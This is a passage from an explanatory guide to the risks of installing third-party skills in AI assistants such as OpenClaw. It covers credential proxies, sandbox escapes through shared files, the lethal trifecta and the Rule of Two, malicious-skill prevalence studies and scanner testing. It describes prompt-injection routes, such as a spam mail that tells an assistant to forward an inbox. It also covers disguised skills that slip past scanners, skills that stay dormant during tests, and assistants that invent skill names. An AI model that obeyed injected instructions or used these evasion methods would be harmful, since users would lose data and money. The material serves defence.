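Cloudflare and Vercel offer a way to keep keys outside their rented sandboxes, and Docker's small virtual machines do the same on a personal computer. This makes keys easier to manage. With Cloudflare's version, each sandbox can have its own key, and users can replace a key without changing anything inside the sandbox.

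The arrangement prevents code from stealing the key but not from misusing the access, because the intermediary attaches the key to any request that fits its rules, whoever wrote the code that sent it. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese trade report on Docker's security advice, gives an example. Code in Docker's sandbox can use the developer's SSH key, a login for remote machines and code repositories, but can't copy it. Docker acknowledges that such code can use the key for as long as the sandbox runs, and it relies on network rules to limit where the key can be used.

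OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws a similar distinction for companies. A valid credential may get an assistant into a system, but it doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised there.

If an intermediary holds the mail password and lets an extension read the mailbox, the extension never sees the password but can still read any password-reset message that arrives. A more limited login, such as one with read-only access to a single folder of invoices, reduces this risk. If the mail provider doesn't offer that, the user can have suppliers send invoices to a separate address that receives nothing else.

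Narrow keys also limit the damage from an intermediary's mistakes. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reported a flaw in Docker's intermediary that could send a developer's real key to an attacker's server. This could happen when a third-party "kit" (a ready-made configuration for an assistant) was updated after the developer had approved it. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November in version 0.55.0. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, it affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

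Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), which carries Docker's own description, rates the flaw as medium, at 5.6. An attack could work only if the user had already approved the service and then launched the altered kit. Those conditions offer little reassurance to people who use unverified extensions, because users normally approve something once and then accept its updates. Docker's software had recorded the approved destinations but didn't check them when it inserted the key. An approval should tie together a key, an extension and a destination, and the intermediary should check all three every time.

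Anyone who used an affected version should upgrade and review the approvals they have given. SC Media adds that developers who find suspicious activity should replace their keys. Docker's logs didn't show when the intermediary had added a key to a request, so a clean log from that period is weak evidence that no key was misused. PCQuest warns that using one key for several projects increases the risk. A separate key for the invoice work, with a spending limit if the model's provider offers one, would confine most of the damage to that job.

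### Files that leave the sandbox

The user will want to take some files out of the sandbox, and other programs will open them. A project folder often contains files that control software on the host, such as editor settings or build scripts. If code in the sandbox can write to those files, whoever wrote that code may eventually be able to run commands on the host with the user's full permissions.

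Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported in July 2026 that they had escaped the sandboxes of four coding assistants, Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity (*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*). In almost every case, the escape worked because trusted software outside the sandbox later relied on something the assistant had written inside it. Three vendors issued patches, while Google downgraded the two findings that concerned it, according to The Next Web (*Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*).

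Sandboxed code can still affect the host through shared files, even with a stronger boundary such as a virtual machine. Docker's sandbox uses one, but by default it shares the project folder with the host while the assistant works on it. @IT reports Docker's warning that the host's software can still reach harmful scripts in that folder, and that the usual list of changes to a project may not show them. Docker has an option to give the assistant its own copy of the project instead.

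Users should treat everything that comes out of the sandbox like a download from a stranger. Code inside the sandbox should not be able to write to configuration files or skill folders. Claude Code and Codex already protect some of these, but a list of protected files covers only the files someone thought to include, and a typical computer has many programs that read settings from unexpected places. It is therefore safer to give the extension a copy of the user's files than to share the originals. The user then takes out only the files the job was supposed to produce.

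For the invoices, that is one spreadsheet. Because spreadsheets can contain formulas and links to outside data, the user should bring out only plain values in four columns. A short import script from a trusted source, running outside the sandbox, can check that the dates are dates and the amounts are numbers. Many account numbers include check digits that reveal a misreading, but these won't expose a thief's account number, which is also valid. Catching that substitution requires comparing the number with a list of suppliers' accounts that the skill has never been able to change. If a number isn't on the list, the user can phone the supplier, using a phone number from older paperwork rather than from the invoice.

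The assistant's reply is also output, and a link in it can carry private data to another site when the user clicks it. A reply from a session with an unverified skill therefore deserves the same caution as the files.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Each is ordinary, and many useful assistants have all three. Together, they let whoever wrote the untrusted content get the assistant to send them the private data. Since no known defence reliably stops prompt injection, Willison concludes that people who combine tools themselves must avoid combining all three abilities.

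The evidence for this is a list of cases in which researchers found leaks of this type between April 2023 and June 2025. It covers more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks, usually by stopping data from being sent out rather than by making the model immune to the instructions. This supports the idea that removing one of the three abilities works, and suggests that the ability to send data out is often the most practical one to remove.

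Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires an assistant to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally, a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does. Meta gives the example of a mail assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, so the message never reaches it. It could run in a test environment, where it has nothing private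 to forward. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An assistant that reads strangers' messages and can delete the user's archive, but can't send anything out, avoids the lethal trifecta but still breaks the Rule of Two. The broader version is better for extensions because harmful code may destroy or alter data without stealing it.

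The rule also allows an assistant to change its permissions partway through a session. It can start with web access and no private data, then lose its outside connections before it opens anything private. The connections must stay off for the rest of the session, because whatever the assistant read on the web is still in the conversation. Installing packages before adding the invoices follows the same logic.

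Both rules are based on reasoning about how attacks work, and neither comes with a measured success rate. Meta says its rule doesn't cover an assistant's mistakes, excessive permissions or false statements in its answers. It also says that a user may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule supplements least privilege but doesn't replace it.

The Rule of Two is stricter for sessions that load unverified extensions. A skill by an unknown author is itself an untrustworthy input, so the session has property A before the work begins. It can then access private data or act on the outside world, but not both.

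### Both rules applied to the invoices

The table applies the two rules to four ways of arranging the invoice job. The second installation is the separate copy of OpenClaw in a virtual machine, with no mail login.

| Arrangement | Untrusted content | Private data | What it can send or change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday assistant with the skill installed | The skill, incoming mail, the scans | The mailbox and the user's documents | It can send mail and change files | Breaks both rules |
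| Everyday assistant without the skill, collecting invoices from mail | Incoming mail | The mailbox | It can send mail | Breaks both rules unless a person approves each message |
| Second installation with an open network | The skill, the scans | The invoices | It can contact any website | Breaks both rules |
| Second installation with a connection only to the model's provider | The skill, the scans | The invoices | It can send requests to the provider and write the spreadsheet | Avoids the trifecta if the user closes the remaining gaps; the Rule of Two depends on the spreadsheet |

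The everyday assistant breaks both rules even if it never loads the skill, because anyone can send it mail. The simplest fix is to collect the attachments without an assistant. Many mail programs can sort messages from known suppliers into a folder without using a model, and the user can save the attachments from there.

In the fourth arrangement, the second Gateway runs outside the container, so its browsing and messaging tools could still send data out, and the user should turn them off. The virtual machine's filter should allow connections only to the model's provider. Code could still send data out through the provider if it can connect under somebody else's account. An intermediary can prevent this by replacing any key in the request with the user's own, as Vercel's firewall does.

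The Rule of Two is less clear about the spreadsheet. Writing a file inside the virtual machine changes nothing outside it, and the state that matters changes only when the user pays. On that reading, the user is the human check and the arrangement passes. But Meta leaves false statements in an assistant's output out of the rule because it considers them less serious, and a false account number could cost the user the full amount of an invoice. The account numbers must therefore be compared with the separate list of suppliers' accounts even when the arrangement satisfies both rules.

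Hidden instructions in a skill's output can also cause harm after the job is done. If the user asks the everyday assistant to mail the finished spreadsheet to an accountant and the assistant opens the file, it reads text that an unverified skill may have written, in a conversation with access to the mail login. The import script's limit of four columns leaves less room for hidden instructions, but a supplier's name is still free text, so the script should accept only names from the user's own list. Alternatively, the user can attach the file to the message without the assistant's help.

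## How often third-party extensions are harmful

Whether an unverified skill is worth setting up a virtual machine for depends partly on how likely it is to be harmful. Published figures range from 0.16% to 80%, mostly because researchers counted different things at different times.

### The February 2026 attack on ClawHub

The best-known count comes from Koi (2026), a company that helps businesses control what software their employees install. At the start of February 2026, it audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw assistant helped examine the skills, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi judged 341 skills (11.9%) malicious, and 335 of these appeared to come from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

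The campaign's skills imitated things people were looking for. Koi counted 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 that posed as YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's own command-line program, so a user who mistyped its name could end up with one. The documentation looked professional, but it told users they first had to install another program, which was malware. On Macs, according to The Hacker News (2026), the malware was Atomic Stealer, which steals information and cryptocurrency wallets.

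The Twitter skill that Meller described used the same trick. A container around the assistant's commands doesn't protect a user who follows such instructions by hand, because the program then runs on the host. The safest response is to refuse any prerequisite from a source the user doesn't already trust, and to install the rest only inside the sandbox.

The six skills outside the campaign were more varied. Three offered a fake login tool. One posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's configuration file to a stranger. The other two were search tools for a betting site, with a backdoor hidden in what looked like ordinary working code, so someone who read only the installation instructions would have found nothing wrong.

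Bitdefender, another security company, reported a higher figure in early February, when it said that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, repeats the figure but gives no sample size, which makes it hard to compare with Koi's. The malicious skills that Koi and Bitdefender found had similar targets. Hackread's *17% of 3rd-Party Add-Ons for OpenClaw Used in Crypto Theft* reports that about 54% of those in Bitdefender's research related to cryptocurrency.

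A third audit, *ClawdPwned*, assessed 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications and judged 49 of them (1.9%) likely malicious. That is less than a sixth of Koi's rate, from a sample nearly as large. The audit may have collected its skills before most of the campaign's uploads or after ClawHub had removed some, or it may have applied a stricter test, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell.

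### Malicious and vulnerable skills

All three of those audits counted malice. Studies that also count carelessness produce much larger percentages.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their software, which combined fixed rules with a language model, found at least one "vulnerability" in 8,126 of these skills (26.1%). That term covered deliberate malice, insecure code and patterns that could cause unintended harm, and the software couldn't reliably tell the three apart. A skill counts whether it steals passwords or only fails to specify an exact version of a package it uses. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because such tools contain attack code for legitimate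 reasons.

The software's mistakes don't change the total much. In a hand-labelled test, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were flagged correctly, and it caught 82.5% of those it should have flagged. If those rates held for the whole collection, the corrected share would be 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or about 27%. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent".

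A month later, four of the same researchers and three others searched the same registries for skills they could confirm were malicious (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). They checked 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in a container with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, which is 0.16% of the original 98,380. The registries have since removed all 157.

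The share of skills with a "vulnerability" was more than 160 times the share confirmed to be malicious, in the same two registries about a month apart. The share with patterns suggesting malice, 5.2%, was more than 30 times the confirmed share.

The 0.16% rate is a lower bound, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and some malware activates later. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. Applying that share to all the unconfirmed candidates adds about 80 skills and raises the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained triggers that stayed dormant during the test, and how many of those skills were malicious is unknown. If all 4,287 candidates were malicious, the rate would be 4.4%, not counting any malicious skills the first search missed.

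*Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that translates a skill's text into logical facts, then checks whether outside material could trigger a serious action without first encountering a safeguard. The program reported a critical risk in more than half of the 13,728 skills it checked, which came mostly from the OpenClaw ecosystem.

To test the program, two of the researchers labelled 541 skills by hand and found at least one risk in 301 of them (55.6%). Of those, 278 let the assistant do something consequential without asking for approval. One wallet skill required approval for payments to outsiders but not for payments to other assistants. A message that appeared to come from another assistant could therefore have triggered a payment, although nobody had written the skill to steal. Clear signs of malice were rare. Only one of the 541 skills contained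 a built-in address for taking orders from an attacker.

The highest figure is for skills that describe themselves inaccurately. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* compared what 49,943 OpenClaw skills declared about themselves with what their code and instructions did, and found at least one mismatch in 80.0%. A mismatch could be something the skill did without declaring it, or a permission it declared but never used. Unused permissions are almost always harmless. Unit 42 sorted 163,754 of the mismatches by cause, using fixed rules for about two-thirds and a language model for the rest. The researchers attributed 81.1% to developers' oversights, mostly errors in documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent.

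Unit 42 found a hostile pattern with several stages, such as reading a password and then transmitting it, in 5.0% of skills, and recommends mandatory review for these. A further 16.8% had a single suspicious step. Unit 42 describes the flagged skills as candidates for review because nobody ran them to see what they did. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), the research paper behind Unit 42's post, dates the collection only to "early 2026", which probably means spring, judging by ClawHub's size at other times.

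| Study | Registry and date | Skills | What it counted, and how | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, start of February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious skills, which a researcher validated | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, to early February 2026 | Those it had analysed | Malicious payloads | About 17% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub, early 2026 | 2,556 | Likely malicious skills, judged against a standard risk list | 1.9% |
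| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 31,132 | Malice, insecure code and risky patterns, by software | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | Malice, from running the skills and reviewing them by hand | 0.16% |
| Wen and colleagues | Chiefly OpenClaw, by April 2026 | 13,728 | Critical weaknesses, by software | More than half |
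| Unit 42 | ClawHub, probably spring 2026 | 49,943 | Any mismatch with the skill's declaration, by software | 80.0% |
| Unit 42 | The same | 49,943 | Hostile patterns with several stages, by software | 5.0% |

Three of these sources come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to report large numbers. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* promotes the company's free skill checker, Koi's post introduces its own scanner, and Unit 42's posts list Palo Alto Networks products. Those products now include Koi's, so the two firms are no longer commercially independent. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and Koi published the name of every skill it judged malicious so that others could check. Academic teams also have a reason to report large numbers when their paper introduces a new detection tool.

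### One campaign and the rate

Koi found that 11.9% of skills were malicious, while Liu, Chen and colleagues found 0.16%. Both were counting malicious skills, so differences in definition can't explain the gap. The kind of registry explains part of it, though the campaign itself matters more. Skills.rest and skillsmp.com mainly index skills that people have put in public code repositories, often without trying to attract users, while people publish on ClawHub so that users will find their skills.

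A single campaign can change the share of a registry's skills that are malicious. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 11.9%, and 335 of them came from the ClawHavoc campaign. Without those uploads, Koi would have found 6 among 2,522, or 0.24%, so the campaign made the share 50 times as high.

That background rate of 0.24% matches the corrected figure for the other two registries. The exact match is luck, since Koi's figure is based on six skills, but both figures suggest that outside a large campaign, well below 1% of extensions are confirmed as malicious.

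The effect also depends on the size of the registry. By late June ClawHub had 65,175 listings, so the same 335 uploads, added to the same background rate, would have raised the malicious share to only about 0.75%. An attacker could offset this by uploading more skills, which takes little effort when they come from a template. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, one actor had produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills that way, each imitating a different brand.

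These rates are shares of listings, but users' risk depends on which skills they install. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of ClawHub skills received 46.93% of all downloads, so a skill in that group averaged about eight times as many downloads as one outside it. If 1% of listings were malicious and had average downloads for their group, they would account for about 0.6% of downloads if all were outside the top group and about 4.7% if all were in it. Attackers would prefer the second case, and Meller's Twitter skill shows it is possible.

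### From February to late 2026

Koi continued scanning and by 16 February had found 824 malicious skills on a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen to at most 7.7%. They also used a wider range of disguises, which now included PDF tools and fake security scanners.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and by blocking downloads of skills flagged as malicious. It has removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns. In June it announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening.

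The registry grew much faster than anyone could read its listings, from 33,399 on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, according to Xiong and Zhang. New listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May. In June, 77.86% of listings had no stars or comments to show what users thought of them. The scanners often disagreed about the same skill, so their verdicts aren't a reliable measure of what share of skills is malicious either. The registries that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied grew even faster. Later in 2026, they found roughly 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as in January.

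Attacks continued at a lower level. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub's scanning had not blocked. Two, published on 17 May, repeated ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite almost exactly but used new servers. One evaded the scanners with a file too large for them to process. Another posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards products that paid its author a commission. The fifth had assistants pool cryptocurrency in a way that let its operator profit first. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

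Unit 42 described individual cases and didn't try to estimate a rate, so its five skills out of tens of thousands don't show that harmful skills are a tiny share. Any rate would also depend heavily on what counts as harmful. A search for skills that steal passwords, for example, would miss financial schemes such as a skill that gives paid advice without disclosing the payment. Removing malicious skills lowers their share of the listings but doesn't help people who have already installed them.

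### Which rate to start from

Koi's count gives a starting estimate of about 12% for the chance that a new ClawHub skill by an unknown author was harmful in February 2026. Koi examined the whole registry, so there is no sampling error, but it could have misjudged some skills, and the situation changed within weeks. The true rate is probably lower by late 2026, because the registry is much larger and scans every skill. Any estimate between 0.2% and 12% is defensible, and a new wave of harmful skills could push the rate higher.

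It still makes sense to plan with 12%. Skills uploaded in an attack campaign are new and come from unknown authors, so malicious skills make up a larger share of new uploads during an attack than of the whole registry. Users also can't tell that a wave has begun until somebody reports it. Overestimating the share leads to some unnecessary caution, while underestimating it could lead to a user losing an email account.

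A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a long-established skill is harmful is about 0.2%, or one in 500. This is the background rate when there is no attack campaign. None of these studies measured established skills separately, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Age helps because it gives people time to notice harm, but only if somebody is looking. An attacker can also take over a trusted author's account, so an update deserves more suspicion than a version people have used for a year.

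"Established" should therefore mean that the extension has an author the user can identify, a long public history and other users who would notice a problem. Download counts are a poor substitute. Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads, stars and five other simple features predicted that a skill would still be on ClawHub a few weeks later. None of the seven did so consistently after controlling for the skills' age and creation date.

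If a user installs five new skills by unrelated unknown authors, each with a 12% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. For five established skills, each with a 0.2% chance, it is about 1%.

Both estimates cover only malicious extensions. The best starting point for estimating how many are vulnerable is the hand-labelled sample from Wen and colleagues, in which about half the skills had a flaw. A flaw's severity depends on what the assistant can do. For example, a missing approval step is dangerous in an assistant that can send email or money, but much less so in one that can only write a spreadsheet.

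There is less evidence about other kinds of extension. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study of MCP servers, which found that 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% contained tool poisoning (harmful instructions in a tool's description). They also cite a study of 52,000 extensions for the code editor VS Code, which found that 5.6% behaved suspiciously. Both studies' figures include negligence as well as malice, so they can't replace the 12%.

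The invoice skill's popularity doesn't qualify it for the lower rate, because the user knows nothing about its author. It also reads scanned documents, which makes it similar to the PDF tools that attackers were imitating by mid-February. Before any check, the user should assume a 12% chance that it is malicious.

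## Checking an extension before it is installed

Checks on the invoice skill can raise or lower its 12% starting estimate. Some take a minute and others an evening, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones that can rule an extension out.

### The right name and the right publisher

Users often ask the assistant which skill to install, and it may name one that doesn't exist. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests to 12 setups (four models used directly and eight assistants) and checked every recommended name against the main registries and GitHub. All 12 invented names, and the invented share ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. It was 25.5% for OpenClaw running GPT-5.4-mini, a small model.

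These are shares of the different names each setup produced, so they don't measure how often a user gets a false recommendation. Many requests produced no recommendation. Claude Code, for example, recommended nothing in 90.9% of cases, but 34.6% of the names it did give were invented. The average share of invented names was higher for real questions from developer forums (43.1%) than for requests based on the description of an existing skill (29.4%).

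An invented name is harmless until somebody publishes a malicious skill under it. An attacker could realistically do this because the invented names are predictable. When the researchers repeated requests ten times each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name 7.8 times on average, and 410 of the 5,669 invented names came from more than one setup. The researchers published a harmless skill under one such name. In an isolated test, Claude Code recommended the name and, when told to install it, found and installed the researchers' skill. The test shows that the attack could work but isn't evidence that anyone is using it.

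An assistant that invents a skill's name is unlikely to catch the mistake. A web search for "file-system-operations" finds plenty of pages whether or not a skill has that name, because the phrase is common. When Yuan and colleagues asked models whether particular skills existed, their balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on real and invented names, was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Supplying real names from a registry cut the share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2% across four open models, but even the best-protected setup named the right skill only about one time in six. Users should therefore find the skill's page in the registry themselves.

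A registry page shows only that someone has published a skill under that name. As ramimac points out, skill names don't belong to particular publishers, and anyone can call their skill "official" or "verified" unless the marketplace prevents it. A link to the registry page from the publisher's own website is better evidence, because an impostor would have to break into the website to add one.

A publisher's other listings can also reveal a malicious skill. By February, VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from one ClawHub user whose listings looked legitimate but consistently delivered malware. A publisher's clean record is weaker evidence that a skill is safe. According to The Hacker News, Bitdefender found that attackers often republish malicious skills under slightly different names, and ClawHub lets people publish from accounts that are only a week old.

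### Signatures and build records

A digital signature lets the user's software check that the holder of a particular private key approved exactly these files. A build record identifies the source code and build service that produced a package. Together, they can reveal that somebody replaced a file on its way from the author to the user.

A valid signature does not show what the code does. An author can sign malware, and so can anyone who steals an honest author's key. If the author is unknown, the signature shows only that the files came from that author.

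Build records help most with files that people can't easily read. Trail of Bits, a security company, made a skill whose compiled code didn't match the readable source beside it, and several scanners passed it (*The sorry state of skill distribution*, 2026). A trustworthy build record would show whether the compiled file came from that source. Without one, the user should refuse any skill that contains compiled files, since few skills need them. ClawHub already bars programs and archives from its skills. Trail of Bits thinks this rules out many attacks without making skills much less useful.

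The company advises organisations to go further and choose skills from a curated collection, where someone has assessed the contents as well as confirmed the source. It maintains one itself. For a home user, the nearest equivalent is a small collection from a publisher they already rely on.

### A fixed version and a waiting period

After an extension has been checked, the user can pin it by its hash to make sure the assistant loads only the checked files. A hash is a short value computed from the files, and changing even one character produces a different value. ClawHub uses SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The user records the hash of the checked version, and their software refuses to load anything that doesn't match. Pinning a version number is weaker if the publisher can change the files without changing the number.

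*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, suggests comparing the hash again before every run to catch skills that have rewritten their own files since the check. This also breaks skills that update themselves, but an unverified skill shouldn't do that.

A hash doesn't cover anything the skill fetches later. If the skill's instructions tell the assistant to follow a web page, the assistant gets whatever the page contains that day. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration from June by the security firm AIR. AIR published a competently written skill for designing web pages. The skill contained no malicious code and, according to AIR, passed every check. AIR then changed the content behind a link that the skill treated as its authoritative documentation. Even a perfect build record would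 not have helped, because the skill's files were exactly what their author had published. AIR sells security products, but Hoppe confirmed part of the account from records on GitHub.

The user should look for instructions to download or consult anything outside the skill's folder, and either save a copy of that material and check it with the rest of the skill, or refuse the skill. A remote MCP server is harder to pin to a checked version, because its code runs on somebody else's machine and the operator can change it at any time.

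Waiting before installing a new version gives other people time to discover whether it is harmful. A short wait also lets the automatic checks finish. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, by the security company CertiK, reports that around March 2026 VirusTotal's verdict on a new skill in the ClawHub registry sometimes took hours or days, and that people could install the skill in the meantime. Waiting a week would cover that delay and several of ClawHub's daily rescans.

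It is unclear what share of malicious skills are discovered within a week, and some remain available for much longer. AIR's skill file was still public on 23 September, three months after AIR described the attack. If half of all malicious skills were removed during the wait, which is only an assumption, the chance that a remaining skill is malicious would fall from 12% to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.88), or about 6.4%.

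Waiting is also risky, because a new version may fix a flaw that attackers already know about. Users should install security fixes sooner for extensions they rely on, after checking what changed.

### What it means to pass a scanner

When somebody publishes a skill on ClawHub, the registry looks up the skill's hash in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no analysis of it, ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, summarises what it does. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw's developers say that scanning is "not a silver bullet" and that a carefully written prompt injection won't appear in a database of known threats.

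ClawHub also runs its own review with another language model. The model's instructions, which CertiK found in the public code, include the lines "You are not a malware classifier. You are an incoherence detector." The model looks for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and what it requests or installs. This check is a sensible way to find a weather tool that requires a password, but it is less suited to finding an exploitable flaw in code that fits the skill's purpose.

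CertiK tested pre-installation checks with a plausible web-search skill that contained an exploitable flaw. ClawHub's reviewer marked the skill suspicious and VirusTotal's result was still pending, yet the skill installed without a meaningful warning. CertiK then used the flaw to run a command on the host.

In June, Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's open-source scanner and the three scanners used by another registry, skills.sh. The researchers took less than an hour to devise and build three of the four skills. An attacker can test a skill against a scanner and revise it until it passes, as with filters for prompt injection, so a scanner's record against careless attackers is weak evidence of how it will do against patient ones.

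Legitimate skills can also look suspicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's skills for office documents include a script that changes how another program loads its code, to work around a sandbox's restrictions. Cisco's scanner rated this a low or medium concern, apparently because it accepted the explanation in the script. Accepting explanations this way had also helped one of Trail of Bits' malicious skills pass.

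Ji and colleagues measured the effect of disguise on a larger scale. They took 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub and disguised them in two ways, keeping the harmful parts. One disguise got past all eight scanners more than 90% of the time. The other, which made smaller changes, got past most of the scanners that rely on fixed rules more than 80% of the time.

These rates count only skills that the scanner had flagged before the researchers disguised them. Two of the eight scanners were slow, so the researchers ran them on a random sample of 100 skills. The researchers made the disguised versions themselves, so the rates show what a determined author could achieve. They don't measure how many authors on ClawHub disguise their skills this way.

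How much a pass should reassure the user depends on three numbers. If p is the chance of malice before the scan, c the share of malicious skills the scanner catches and f the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags, then the chance that a skill which passes is malicious is

p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 new skills, of which 120 are malicious.

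| | Malicious skills left | Harmless skills left | Chance that one of them is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 120 | 880 | 12% |
| After passing, if the scanner catches 90% | 12 | 836 | 12 ÷ 848, or about 1.4% |
| After passing, if disguise cuts the catch rate to 10% | 108 | 836 | 108 ÷ 944, or about 11.4% |

The scan removes most of the risk from undisguised malware but almost none from disguised malware, and the user sees the same result either way. The 10% figure is realistic. In a separate test by Ji and colleagues, Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of real malicious skills in their original form and about 10% after either kind of disguise.

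A scanner's warning is also more likely to be right when malicious skills are more common. If 12% of skills are malicious, the same scanner flags 108 malicious skills and 44 harmless ones, so about 71% of its warnings are right. Among long-established skills, of which 0.2% are malicious, only about 3.5% of its warnings would be right. Liu, Chen and colleagues similarly confirmed only 3.7% of their suspicious skills as malicious. A warning is therefore reason enough to choose something else when a skill is new and its author unknown, but for an established skill it is a reason to look more closely.

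### A trial run in a throwaway sandbox

An attacker can disguise malicious code, but to steal a password the code still has to read it and send it somewhere. A trial run executes the extension in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable, while monitoring software records what it does.

Ji and colleagues built a tool that checks skills before they are installed. When a skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key, the tool supplies a labelled dummy instead and follows the label through files, programs and the model's conversation. It reports the skill if labelled data goes to an unapproved destination, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source.

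The labels matter because many harmless skills both open a settings file and use the network. Without the labels, the tool wrongly flagged 16% of harmless skills, up from 2%.

They compared the tool with Cisco's scanner and with a language model that simply read each skill and judged whether it was malicious. They measured the catch rates below on 622 real malicious skills, separate from the 1,613, and the false alarms on a set of harmless skills.

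| Method | Caught in original form | Caught after light disguise | Caught after heavy disguise | Harmless skills wrongly flagged | Average time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% | 21 seconds |
| A model reading the skill | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 14.0% | 38 seconds |
| Monitored trial run | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2.0% | 153 seconds |

The trial run caught 87.3% of malicious skills on average, and its detection rate, unlike the scanner's, fell little when the skills were disguised. On an easier, artificial set of attacks, it caught about 97%. If a skill with a 12% chance of being malicious passes a trial run with the 87.3% detection rate, that chance falls to about 1.7%.

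That is the best result of any check here, but the tool may do worse in practice. The 622 skills came from a collection of 703, after the researchers left out 81 whose harmful part they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If the tool had missed all 81, it would have caught about 77%. This matters to Mac users, since malware written for macOS may do nothing in a Linux sandbox. The 2% false-alarm rate is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on three false alarms in 150 tests of 50 harmless skills, each in three forms.

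Most of the misses happened because the assistant read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to observe. An assistant with a different model, or the same one on another day, might have complied. Other skills needed a server or an account that the test didn't provide, and a few ran out of time. A skill can also check for signs that it is in a test and do nothing harmful until the test is over. Running it several times with different requests makes this harder, but repeated runs can't prove that a skill is harmless.

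A home user probably won't have monitoring this thorough, but a simpler trial is still useful. The user can try the extension in a virtual machine with a fresh copy of the assistant, a few fake passwords and some invented documents, then delete the machine. The virtual machine needs the same network filter as the earlier setup, and the filter should also record the connections it blocks. If the extension has no reason to use the network, an attempt to reach an unfamiliar site is enough to reject it, even though the filter blocked the attempt.

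### The assistant's own reading of the code

The easiest check is to ask the assistant whether an extension looks safe, but this worked badly in 2025. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples. It then asked six models to turn the projects into tools and counted how often each model refused because it had noticed a danger.

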